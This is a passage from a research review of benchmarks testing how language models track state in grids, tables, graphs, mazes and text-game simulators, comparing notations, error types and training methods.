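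Some failures in Grid-Bench were slips. In 51 of the 192 histories, Claude 5 Sonnet failed at one length and then answered correctly at a greater one, even though the longer history includes every event in the shorter one. Later events sometimes overwrite the cells the model got wrong, but the model can also do better on a second attempt at the same events.

### How wrong the wrong grids are

GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong grids had a median of two wrong cells after one event, four after 16 and 33 after 64. Across all its readable grids at 64 events, it got 82% of cells right, while copying the starting grid would have got 51% right. MiniMax M2.5 got 52% right, copying would again have got 51%, and fewer than half of its grids were better than the copy. *ScratchWorld* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) warns that other tests of world models can also reward copying when little changes.

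Most wrong grids after 64 events contained errors in both changed and unchanged cells, but errors were more frequent in the changed ones:

| Model, after 64 events | Changed cells right | Unchanged cells right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40% | 73% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 30% | 73% |

So the models had more trouble updating cells than preserving them. Some of the errors in cells that ended unchanged may also be failed updates, since a cell can change and then change back.

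Models with similar exact-match scores can make errors of very different sizes. After eight events, Kimi K2.5 got 33 grids right and MiniMax M2.5 got 31. In the 84 cases where both returned a readable but wrong grid, Kimi had a median of 14 wrong cells and MiniMax had 67. Error size also varies between operations. GPT-5.6 Sol got no MOVE or LAYER grid right after 64 events, but its median error was about ten cells for MOVE and 103 for LAYER. A misplaced piece usually affects two cells, whereas a region with the wrong outline can grow further into the grid at each event.

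After 64 events, about 30% of the six models' failures were empty or invalid answers, such as ones that listed a cell twice or gave a value the rules don't allow. GPT-5.6 Sol returned only one such answer. Claude 5 Sonnet returned 134, so 58 of its 192 answers were valid grids.

The token limit may have contributed to this. A list of 130 cells takes very roughly a thousand tokens, so writing out the whole grid after each of 64 events would use about half the limit before any reasoning about the rules. The invalid answers also make Claude 5 Sonnet hard to compare with the others. It got 90.5% of cells right in its valid grids, more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but those grids were probably for easier cases. An answer with no occupied cells would have scored 56.5% on those cases, compared with 48.8% on GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the correct final grids for Claude 5 Sonnet's cases were emptier and shorter to write.

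### Misreading the grid and misapplying the rule

Grid-Bench scores only the final grid, so its results don't show at which event a model went wrong, or whether it misread the state or misapplied the rule. In the Alien Grid task by Chapra and colleagues, the model writes out a 3 by 3 grid of digits after every operation, so the first wrong grid can be compared with the correct one just before it. Because the model has only nine digits to read, that first mistake is more likely to come from misapplying the rule than from misreading the grid.

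In one of their examples, Llama 3.3 had to rotate the grid clockwise by 90 degrees but flipped it from left to right instead.

```
Before     Rotated    Flipped
1 2 3      7 4 1      3 2 1
4 5 6      8 5 2      6 5 4
7 8 9      9 6 3      9 8 7
```

The flipped grid is tidy and contains every digit once, but only three cells match the correct answer. In runs with a mistake, the three stronger models made their first one at the eighth or ninth step on average, and the two weaker models made theirs around the third. Almost no answers had formatting errors. After five steps, the stronger models gave the correct grid in 58% to 70% of cases, so these older models were unreliable even with a tiny grid and a written record of every step.

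*Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on grids drawn with dots, letters and other symbols. One task was to say which quarter of the grid contained an X. With or without extended reasoning, Claude was right 98% of the time on the five smallest grids and about 60% of the time on the largest, which were up to 300 cells wide. GPT-4o was right 22% of the time on the largest grids, no better than guessing.

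Bai and colleagues compared each answer with the position where the model had placed the X. The models usually named the correct quarter for that position, but the position was wrong. In a second task, they had to reflect the X across the middle of the grid and give its new coordinates. The Claude models always calculated the reflection correctly from the position they had read, but scored 0% on the largest grids because they had misread the X's position. The OpenAI models also made mistakes in calculating the reflection. In a third task, the models had to name the letters nearest to and farthest from the X, and about half of each model's errors were arithmetic mistakes.

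The researchers also tested a sliding task much like MOVE, in which an X slides until it meets a wall or the edge. On the smallest grids, Claude without extended reasoning got 92% of single slides right, but only 32% in sequences of six, even though each slide counted as correct if it followed from the model's previous position. Writing out the intermediate positions did not significantly improve accuracy. Models often moved the X through walls, and Bai and colleagues could not tell whether the models had misread where the walls were or ignored them.

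These models are now old, and each result for a given grid size comes from only ten runs, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu, 2026) reports that the newest models could solve its text-grid tasks, though they might still fail on harder versions. The distinction between the two kinds of error is still useful for interpreting Grid-Bench. Its prompts give coordinates, so a model doesn't have to count dots to locate a piece and should misread positions less often. The near-perfect copies only partly support this, because a model can copy a list without working out which cells are neighbours, and most of the operations require that.

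### Layouts that models learn but don't use

A model may also represent a layout internally without being able to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the cells of a 4 by 4 or 5 by 5 grid, then gave models the sequence of words visited by a random walk through the grid. The text never mentions a grid, but words from neighbouring cells repeatedly appear next to each other.

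As the walk grew longer, the activations of three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 came to reflect the grid. The closer two words' cells were, the closer their activations were. An earlier study had found this effect, and Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models could use it.

In the first test, the models had to continue the walk with any neighbouring word. They did this reliably when the walk was part of their own response, but struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to begin a new response, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the message from the response. The activations reflected the grid equally well in both cases, so a worse internal layout can't explain the difference.

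In the second test, the model read the walk and then several pairs of words related by a rule, such as "two cells down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. The pairs show which direction is down, which the walk alone doesn't. The four models got at most about 40% right on the 4 by 4 grid and generally less on the larger one. For the simpler rule "one cell down", even a score of 40% is weak evidence that a model has a usable layout of the grid, because choosing a random neighbour from the walk scores about a third.

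When the prompt instead listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so they could learn the rule from the examples. Lepori and colleagues also found that the same words' activations reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. They call such representations inert, meaning that a researcher can read the layout from the activations but the model doesn't use it for the task.

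GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with smaller versions of both, could reason in writing and did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect once the prompt stated the coordinates. They could also usually tell from a walk that it came from a 4 by 4 or 5 by 5 grid, but this doesn't require working out where every word goes. Grid-Bench gives coordinates from the start, so its scores don't measure how well a model can discover a layout for itself.

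### What the ban on tools means

Grid-Bench forbids tools, so it measures how well a model carries out the rules itself. An agent that can run code can do the task more easily by translating the rules into a short program and running it on all 64 events. If the program is correct, the answer is just as reliable for a longer history.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, compared three ways of solving 40 kinds of problem, including arithmetic, sorting and graph algorithms. Six mostly small or older models got 17.2% right when they reasoned in ordinary language and 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked through it themselves. When Python ran the same programs, the score rose to 48.8%. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from having a computer execute the steps, rather than from writing them as code.

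GPT-5.6 Sol also does much better on grid puzzles when it can use a computer. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran it as a coding agent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzles whose rules the player must discover. At its highest reasoning setting, it completed every level, even when Rodionov required it only to describe the game in text and not to maintain a program that simulates it. It could still run code at any time. We can't infer a Grid-Bench score from this result because the games are a different task, come from the easier public set, and were available before the model's release.

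Running code doesn't correct a model's mistakes about the rules. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, the models still failed half the problems when Python ran the code. In Grid-Bench, a program that moved the rear piece first would run without error but give a wrong grid whenever two pieces stood one behind the other.

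## Tables, graphs and mazes written in different notations

Grid-Bench gives every grid as a list of cells with coordinates. The same grid could also be written as rows of digits, and a model might then score differently on the same task. Researchers measure this effect by writing one table, graph or maze in several notations and asking the same questions about each version.

### One structure in several notations

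A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines, called edges, that join some of them. Here are two ways to write a graph with five nodes and five edges:

```
Edge list    Adjacency matrix
A-B            A B C D E
A-C          A 0 1 1 0 0
B-D          B 1 0 0 1 0
C-D          C 1 0 0 1 0
D-E          D 0 1 1 0 1
             E 0 0 0 1 0
```

In prose, the same graph is "A has edges to B and C, and D has edges to B, C and E." All three versions contain the same information, but each makes different questions easy to answer. The prose names D's neighbours together, while the edge list spreads them over three lines. To check whether an edge joins B and E, a reader needs only one entry of the matrix, but has to count along the row to find it.

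Here is a small table as CSV, Markdown and JSON:

```
item,shelf,stock
bolts,A2,40
nuts,B1,15

| item  | shelf | stock |
|-------|-------|-------|
| bolts | A2    | 40    |
| nuts  | B1    | 15    |

[{"item": "bolts", "shelf": "A2", "stock": 40},
 {"item": "nuts", "shelf": "B1", "stock": 15}]
```

JSON repeats the column name beside every value, whereas in CSV only a value's position in its line shows which column it belongs to. The repeated names make JSON longer. In *MapTab* (2026), a benchmark that combines maps with tables, JSON took more than twice as many tokens as CSV, but models did about equally well with both.

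### Cells that are far apart in the text

As with grids, writing a table row by row separates each cell from the one below it. In a table with 64 columns, the two cells are 64 places apart.

In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) measured how the order in which a table is written affects how well models look up values in it. They wrote tables of 256 cells either row by row, with the column names at the top, or column by column, with each name beside its values. Three small models had to find the row with a given value in one column and return that row's value in another column. On tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, the models did 42 to 54 percentage points better when the table was written row by row. On tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, they did 35 to 59 points better when it was written column by column.

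The wrong answers were mostly other cells from the same table, so Ma and colleagues could check which part of the search had failed. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen Coder, on the two hardest combinations:

| Table and notation | Right row | Right column | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rows, 64 columns, written by rows | 69.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 64 rows, 4 columns, written by columns | 7.0% | 77.0% | 6.7% |

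A cell picked at random would be in the right place along the short side 25% of the time and along the long side 1.6%. The model therefore usually found the group of values that the notation kept together, but could barely count to the right position within it. Label placement also affected the score. In a separate test with 16 table shapes, the column version scored 36.4% with each name beside its values and 6.0% with all the names at the top.

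Distance between related records also causes errors in tasks that don't involve counting. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues gave Qwen Coder labelled records such as "Red=apple" and asked which value two groups shared. With 16 values per group, it was right 33% of the time when each group's records were together and 11% when the groups were thoroughly mixed. All these models had about three or four billion parameters and answered immediately, so the low scores are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail.

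### Symbols that merge into one token

Tokens often combine characters that a model needs to tell apart. In a text map for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a single token may cover several squares. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested models on tasks that need little reasoning once the characters are clear. These included answering simple questions about Sokoban maps and checking whether a Gomoku board contained five stones in a row.

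| Model | Sokoban maps | Gomoku, diagonal lines | Tokens used on Gomoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48% | 34% | 472 |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 94% | 11,618 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 30% | 2,213 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% | 81% | 13,801 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 74% | 42% | 2,069 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 89% | 97% | 13,037 |

The two o4-mini rows make the best comparison because they concern the same model. With about six times as many tokens, it went from missing most diagonal lines to finding nearly all of them. DeepSeek-R1 shows how this can work. In its reasoning, it spelled out each row of the board character by character before looking for lines. The models could therefore recover the separate symbols, but they used many more tokens to do so.

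Hou and colleagues also used probes to recover how many of each character a string contained from a small Qwen model, and accuracy rose sharply over the first two or three layers. The experiment did not test for the order of the characters, which a map also requires.

Merging characters into one token is not always harmful, so separating them with spaces is not a reliable remedy. Bai and colleagues asked models which quarter of a grid contained an X. They normally put spaces between the grid's dots, and adding lines through the centre of such a grid helped only moderately. When they added the lines and removed the spaces, so that up to 32 dots could form one token, Claude models were right almost 100% of the time and OpenAI's models 80%.

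Even a whole word's token can change with the notation. *Say Anything but This* (2026) reports that many words have one token when they follow a space and another when they don't. "Nuts" may therefore be one token in the Markdown table and a different one in the CSV version, though the word looks the same to a person in both.

### Mazes as lists and as drawings

Mazes are a good test of notation because a program can check the answer and a maze can be written as either a graph or a picture. The example below shows a three-by-three maze in both forms. The list gives every pair of cells with an opening between them, identifying each cell by row, then column. In the drawing, S is the start, E is the end and # is a wall.

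```
Connections                   Drawing
(0,0)-(0,1)  (0,1)-(0,2)      S . . . .
(0,1)-(1,1)  (1,0)-(1,1)      # # . # #
(1,1)-(1,2)  (1,2)-(2,2)      . . . . .
(1,0)-(2,0)  (2,0)-(2,1)      . # # # .
                              . . . # E
```

A model can find the next step in the list by looking for another pair that contains its current cell. To move up or down in the drawing, it has to work out which character lies directly above or below, five places away in the text. The drawing also needs extra characters for the walls, so the route through five cells passes over nine characters.

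Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, gave four models 50 mazes of each size from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9. The models had to return the shortest path, and an answer counted only if it matched the reference path exactly. These are the scores when the prompt told the models to reason step by step:

| Model | 5×5 list | 5×5 drawing | 7×7 list | 7×7 drawing | 9×9 list | 9×9 drawing |
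|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

With 50 mazes per score, chance can't explain gaps as large as Gemini's on the smaller mazes. But the advantage of the list depended on the prompt. Without the instruction to reason, Gemini solved 8% of the 5 by 5 mazes from lists and 34% from drawings. With the instruction, it solved 86% from lists and still 34% from drawings. A list is easy to search in writing, one connection at a time, while each step of a search through a drawing depends on reading a position correctly.

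The drawings may also have required more work than the lists. A 5 by 5 maze drawn as in the example above takes up at least 9 by 9 characters, and the model has to convert positions in the drawing back into cell numbers. The paper's sample drawing has no open route from start to end, so it doesn't establish how the test mazes looked.

GPT-5 mini is the exception, with low scores in both notations. It probably understood the smaller mazes better than these scores suggest. When Li and colleagues asked it to compare distances along the paths of 5 by 5 mazes, again given as lists, it answered all 200 questions correctly, and it almost certainly had to find the shortest paths to do so. The exact-match rule may partly explain the low scores, since the mazes contained loops and could have more than one shortest path.

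### Follow-up questions about the same maze

Those distance questions came in sets of four, and the last question repeated the first. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would reuse its earlier work, as they would expect if it had built a lasting representation of the maze. Gemini and GPT-5 mini mostly repeated the whole search. Claude often referred to its earlier analysis and gave a short answer. DeepSeek also gave a short answer, but its accuracy on 5 by 5 mazes rose from 50% to 84% when the question was repeated, so it must have changed its answer in at least a third of those mazes.

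The researchers conclude that models treat each question separately instead of accumulating spatial knowledge. DeepSeek's inconsistency supports this, but reusing earlier work is a poor measure of understanding, because a model that can look back at the full list of connections has little need to remember a map. GPT-5 mini repeated its work and was right every time on the smallest mazes, while Claude's answers to both questions were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

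In a second test, models answered three questions about the corners and centre of a maze. The prompt encouraged them to reuse their work, but every model's accuracy on the third question was within three points of its average on the first two. They had little to reuse, because the third question required comparing the distances from the top right corner to the bottom left corner and to the centre, and the first two questions required neither distance.

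### Graphs in four encodings

*Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) described random graphs in nine text encodings and tested PaLM, an early Google model with 62 billion parameters, on questions about them. PaLM listed a node's neighbours correctly 19.8% of the time when the text was a list of edges, and 53.8% of the time when it gave each node together with its neighbours. But the second encoding produced the lowest accuracy of the nine when the question was whether two nodes shared an edge. Across all the encodings, PaLM averaged 44.5% on that question, below the 54% it would have scored by always answering "no".

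Later benchmarks cover harder problems. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GT Bench, which contains 24 graph problems. Each problem is written as prose, as structured text with keywords and indentation, as a matrix, and as an adjacency list, which gives each node's neighbours. The models had to answer without running code.

| Model | Adjacency list | Matrix | Structured text | Prose | Best minus worst |
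|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 42.7% | 38.8% | 44.9% | 43.7% | 6.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 47.6% | 45.3% | 43.7% | 45.5% | 3.9 points |
| QwQ-32B | 71.3% | 62.1% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 9.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 82.5% | 80.6% | 80.9% | 1.9 points |
| o3-mini | 90.2% | 89.0% | 89.9% | 87.4% | 2.8 points |

Differences on single tasks can be larger than these averages. On sparse graphs, which have few edges, accuracy at deciding whether a path connects two nodes ranged from 60.5% to 89.1% depending on the encoding. Prose tended to work best on sparse graphs and matrices on dense ones. This makes sense because a matrix has the same number of entries however many edges there are, so most of its entries are zeros when the graph is sparse. A prose description gets longer with each edge and becomes very long for a dense graph.

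The problem usually affects accuracy more than the encoding does. QwQ-32B got 86% of the easier problems right and 38% of the harder ones, which mostly involve dense graphs or counting many possibilities. Most of the graphs have only 6 to 40 nodes, though some trees are larger. Xu and colleagues cite another benchmark, GrAlgoBench, in which large reasoning models' accuracy fell below 50% on graphs with more than 120 nodes.

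Choosing an encoding to suit each problem improves accuracy. Phi-4's accuracy on the easier problems rose from 53.5% to 69.1% when it was given a small selector trained to choose the encoding and a second component that breaks the solution into steps. The selector accounted for a little over half of the gain.

### Looking up and editing table cells

Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced basic tests for tables, such as finding a cell and returning a whole row. *SleuthBench* (2026) cites their work as a reason to let models query tables through Python instead of putting them in the prompt.

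*TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) adapted the tests and wrote the same tables in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown. The notation barely affected the strongest models' accuracy on ordinary questions about the contents. GPT-5.2 got 57% to 58% right in all three notations, and Gemini 3 Flash got 65% to 66%. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) also reports mostly modest differences between HTML and Markdown, with HTML ahead for seven of eleven agents.

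Finding a cell or returning a row by its number was much harder, whether the models received text or images. Columns were easier, probably because they have names and the rows have to be counted. Some mistakes came from the numbering convention. With images of tables, telling GPT-5.2 to count from zero and leave out the header raised its score for identifying the first cell by 84 points.

When a model edits a table, it must also preserve what the edit shouldn't affect, and *DSV-Mem* (2026) defines its edits partly by this requirement. If an instruction changes a few scattered cells, for example, every other cell must stay the same unless its value depends on a changed cell. Reordering the rows must not add, remove or alter any of them.

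The notation determines how much text such an edit changes. Replacing "nuts" with "washers" changes one word in the CSV table above, but in the Markdown version every line needs new padding to keep the columns aligned. Adding a column changes every line of both. A model can make a preservation error on each extra line it has to rewrite.

Even models that read maps well have difficulty with padding. When Hou and colleagues asked models to write tables with aligned columns, the highest alignment rate was 59%, for o4-mini at high effort. GPT-5 reached 36% and scored 0.66 for the contents of the cells, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4. Copying a grid unchanged is easier, and the models in Grid-Bench did it almost perfectly.

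### The same document in another file format

In July 2026, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Not as Sweet by Another Name* how file formats affect decisions. They uploaded 1,000 cases as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV to document services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, all running older or smaller models. The cases included medical exam questions, health records and predictions of credit card default.

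On average, the decision differed between at least two formats in 41% of cases. In one example, the OpenAI service had to choose which of two patients should receive care first. It correctly found no medical reason to prefer either when given plain text, but when given CSV it chose one and cited the patients' jobs. On the health records, average accuracy was 93% with plain text and 68% with CSV, and accuracy fell by 56 points for Alibaba's service.

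The services sometimes answered differently when given the same file again, so random variation must account for some of the 41%, though probably only a small part. On the two sets of cases with known answers, decisions differed between formats 44% of the time, and taking the majority of three runs in each format reduced this by only seven percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues then tried format routing, which converts every file to the format that has worked best for that service and type of task. This inevitably removed almost all the disagreement, because every file then arrived in the same format. The improvement in accuracy is more informative. On health records supplied as CSV, the OpenAI service's accuracy rose from 69.9% to 98.7% when the files were first converted to Markdown. The researchers chose the best formats from results they had already collected, and they expect the choices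 will need updating as services change.

Some of these failures may come from the way each service processes a file before passing it to the model. The worst format differed from service to service. OpenAI's service, for instance, extracts the contents with a code tool. If such a tool shortens long cells when it displays a CSV file, the model never receives the full text. This could help explain why the OpenAI service lost 52 points on exam questions in CSV, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of file processing from the model's own errors.

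### Structure or habit

Li and colleagues take the gap between lists and drawings as a sign that models rely on habits tied to one representation, but the gap alone doesn't establish this, because some notations require more work from the reader. People multiply more easily with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones, although they understand the same numbers in both.

The other possibility is that a model misreads the structure but can work with it once it has read it correctly. The tests by Ma and colleagues fit this explanation, since the models often found the right row and then miscounted the columns. o4-mini's improvement at Gomoku when it had more tokens to spell out the board fits it too. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) adds evidence from inside 16 models. Across the different designs, early layers encoded the table broadly and middle layers picked out the cells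 that the question concerned.

Habit better explains some other results. Herbst and colleagues (2025), cited by Xu and colleagues, found that renaming a graph's nodes could change models' answers, although it changes neither the amount of reading nor the calculation. GPT-4o scored 40.3% when given all four encodings of a graph at once, lower than with its worst single encoding, and Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. A model that can extract the same structure from any of the encodings should lose little from seeing all four, though the longer prompts may have contributed to the drop.

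Stronger models seem to depend less on the notation, in part because they can translate it. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested models on pictures of mazes, which GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the time and GPT-5.4 91%. Both models turned the picture into text and then searched the text for a route. Claude models searched in the same way but did worse because they misread the grid, including its size.

Li and colleagues did not ask their models to turn each maze drawing into a list of connections before looking for a path. Scoring that list separately from the path would show how much of Gemini's 52-point gap on the smallest mazes comes from misreading the drawing.

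## Text games simulated by a language model

A program called an engine normally runs a text game. It stores the state, applies the rules and prints what the player sees. A language model can take over this job by reading the current state and the player's action and writing the next state. Programming a simulated world by hand can take experts weeks or months, whereas a language model has already learned a good deal about how ordinary things behave. It needs that knowledge because in these games water flows, food warms up and washing machines finish their cycles.

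In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) introduced ByteSized32-State-Prediction, a test of this ability. They took 32 short, human-written games about scientific or everyday ideas, such as mixing paint or setting the temperature of a bath. They set one game aside for worked examples and recorded 76,369 transitions from the other 31. The transitions come from a successful run through each game and from every valid action that departs from that run by a single step.

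### Turning on a tap

Each state is a list of objects in JSON, about ten on average. An entry gives the object's name and number, properties such as whether it is open or dirty, and what it contains. In one example, a cup stands in a sink and the player turns on the tap. The state changes in two stages:

```
                    Sink    Cup           Stove
Before              off     empty         off
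After the action    on      empty         off
After the world     on      holds water   off
```

Wang and colleagues treat the stages as two functions, with s′ as the state between them:

s′ = F_act(s(t), a(t))

s(t+1) = F_env(s′)

F_act applies the direct effect of the player's action, which here is turning on the sink. F_env applies the changes that happen at every step whatever the player does, which here is the cup filling. Either function may leave the state unchanged. For example, if the player picks up an apple, F_act changes the state but F_env may not.

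The researchers tested each function separately and also tested whole steps, for which the model had to give the player's score and say whether the game was over. They always supplied the true previous state, so errors could not build up from one step to the next.

### GPT-4's results in 2024

The main test used GPT-4 on 2,954 transitions. For each kind of action, the sample included up to ten transitions that changed something and up to ten that did not. The prompt contained rules that a human expert wrote, rules that GPT-4 wrote after reading the game's code, or no rules. GPT-4 returned either a full rewrite of the state or a state difference. The table gives the share of completely correct answers when the prompt contained rules.

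| Rules by | Should the state change? | Whole step: rewrite / difference | Action only: rewrite / difference | World only: rewrite / difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 59.0% / 59.5% | 76.1% / 75.2% | 44.1% / 49.7% |
| GPT-4 | no | 62.8% / 72.2% | 73.0% / 89.5% | 61.9% / 93.8% |
| Human | yes | 59.9% / 51.6% | 77.1% / 68.4% | 38.6% / 22.2% |
| Human | no | 63.5% / 73.9% | 77.5% / 90.2% | 73.8% / 92.3% |

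On transitions that changed something, GPT-4 predicted the whole step correctly at most 59.9% of the time. It got at most 77.1% of the action's own effects right and 49.7% of the changes the world made on its own. Without rules, the latter figure was no higher than 24.4%. This is unsurprising, since a reader can guess that a stove heats a pot but not by how many degrees per turn. GPT-4 predicted the game's score and outcome correctly 92% of the time with rules it had written itself, compared with 62% without rules.

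GPT-4 handled most simple yes-or-no properties well. Its mistakes were mostly in properties that required arithmetic, such as temperatures, or everyday or scientific knowledge, such as a camera's settings or whether a bulb in a circuit lights up. When it predicted a whole step at once, it also tended to focus on the action and leave out changes by the world that it could predict when asked about them alone. In the tap example, it would make an update error by turning on the sink but leaving the cup empty.

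Wang and colleagues calculate that a simulator with 59.9% accuracy per step would have less than a 1% chance of getting through ten steps without an error, though this assumes that all ten steps change the game state.

### Full rewrite or state difference

In the difference format, the model writes one list of objects that have changed and another of objects that have disappeared. For the tap, it lists the sink and the cup but not the stove. If nothing changes, both lists are empty, which is much easier to write correctly than ten complete objects. With the rules that GPT-4 had written, the difference format raised its accuracy on whole steps in which nothing changes from 63% to 72%. When it predicted only the world's part of those steps, accuracy rose from 62% to 94%.

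When nothing changes in a step, the correct difference is empty, so the remaining errors on these steps can't be copying slips. GPT-4 reported a change that had not happened in more than a quarter of these whole steps.

Listing only the differences did not reliably improve accuracy when something changed. Accuracy on whole steps barely moved with GPT-4's rules and fell by eight points with human-written rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could already write the full state in the right format, so the difference format mostly made the task more complicated. Also, if the model forgets to list an object that changed, its answer counts as a prediction that the object stayed the same. In a full rewrite, the model has to write out every object, which gives it a chance to update each one.

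A difference in this test is also longer than it sounds, because the model must rewrite the whole entry for each changed object. If the player puts a plate into a mug, the entries for the player and the mug both change, because each lists what it contains. If a model updates only the mug, both entries list the plate. A model can also make a preservation error in any other property of an entry it rewrites.

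In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues find that designers mostly choose a format based on the size of the state. Full rewrites are common for games and program output, where states are short. Differences are common for web pages, which can run to thousands of tokens even though a click typically changes only a few elements. In some systems, the model first describes the change and then writes the complete state. Patches, which change part of a file, work on the same principle as state differences.

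### People on the same task

Four of the paper's authors also took the test on a small sample and got 80% right, compared with 49% for GPT-4. This gap is hard to interpret because of how the sample was chosen. It came from the five games in which GPT-4 had been worst at predicting the effects of actions, and within each game the researchers tried to pick ten transitions that GPT-4 had got right and ten that it had got wrong. This largely fixed GPT-4's score in advance, but not the human score. The four authors also knew the benchmark well, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they predicted whole steps or only the effects of actions.

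A game about taking a photograph provides better evidence, because the people got 83% right and GPT-4 got nothing right. The researchers were looking for ten GPT-4 successes and evidently could not find them, so GPT-4 must have failed on nearly every transition. Selection within the game therefore can't explain the difference. In a game about clean energy, the people got only 50% right, which suggests that some rules were hard for anyone to apply.

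### Training a small model on the games

*RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for this test. The model returned state differences because such a small model has difficulty writing long JSON correctly. It was first trained to imitate 4,237 correct answers from the larger DeepSeek-R1, and then trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely. One version rewarded only completely correct answers, while another also gave partial credit, mostly for the properties that should have changed.

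| Model | Unchanging steps | Changing steps | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After imitation | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement, no partial credit | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| Reinforcement, partial credit | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The small model nearly matched GPT-4 overall, but the overall score is a poor measure. The averages imply that about 59% of the test transitions change nothing, so a program that always answered "no change" would score about 59%, beating one of the two reinforcement-trained models and coming within five points of the other. On steps that change the state, the small model was far behind GPT-4. GPT-4's scores in this table also come from the difference format. When it rewrote the full state, it got up to 59.9% of those steps right.

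The balance of the training data affects which kind of error a model makes. Over 85% of the available transitions change nothing, and Wu and colleagues discarded most of these. When they kept more, the model got better at recognizing that nothing changed and worse at predicting changes. They also used this method to train a model to predict which elements of a web page change after an action. Its score, which accounts for both missed and invented changes, rose from 50% to 65%.

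### Predicting the game's reply

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained simulators on much more data and for a different kind of output. Their simulators write what the game would print after an action, such as a message that the player has picked up a pillow. Researchers often call that text the next state, although it usually describes only part of the state. The simulator has to work out the rest from the earlier messages.

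Some of the world state, such as the contents of a closed cabinet, can't be worked out. Li and colleagues therefore gave the simulator a hidden description of the starting state for ALFWorld, a game of household tasks, and SciWorld, a game of simple science experiments. They had no such description for TextWorld or for WebShop, a simulated online shop.

GPT-4o played the games to produce the training data, with 40,000 runs for each of the first three environments and 70,000 for WebShop. The researchers kept both failed and successful runs. They then trained two open models to predict every reply and whether the task was complete, and compared their exact-match scores with those of models that received only a prompt.

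| Simulator | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 99.7% | 98.6% | 70.5% | 77.2% |

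No prompted model exceeded 77% on ALFWorld, while both trained models passed 99%. For the three games, accuracy came close to its maximum with about 20,000 runs, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did almost as well as one with seven billion. Accuracy on WebShop kept rising up to 70,000 runs and improved more with larger models. The ALFWorld simulator also worked well for new layouts and new types of room, which is less surprising given that the hidden description lists where everything is.

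Exact match understates how well the prompted models track the game's state, because it also requires them to predict the game's wording. In one TextWorld run, the real game described a door with the words "it is what it is", while a trained simulator wrote that the door looked well-built. The door's state was the same in both. TextWorld phrases such descriptions in many ways, so even a simulator that tracked every object perfectly would often fail to match the text. This varied wording probably explains much of why the trained models stopped at about 70%. Li and colleagues call exact match a conservative lower bound for this game.

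Three examples raised GPT-5's score on TextWorld from 9% to 44%. So few examples can show a style of writing much more fully than they can teach the rules of a game, so part of the advantage from training must be familiarity with the style, though the scores don't show how much.

In a fifth environment, StableToolBench, the simulator imitates replies from online services. The trained models scored about 49%, while every prompted model scored zero. When asked for the codes of Japanese banks, a trained simulator returned a list of invented banks with invented codes. Better state tracking would not have helped, because the correct reply depended on a database that the simulator had never seen.

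### Replaying plans in the real game

Because wording matters so much to exact match, Li and colleagues also measured whether a plan made in the simulated game works in the real one. They first let an agent attempt a set of tasks in the real game. The same agent then attempted them in the simulated game, and the researchers replayed its actions from there in the real game. The consistency ratio compares the two success rates:

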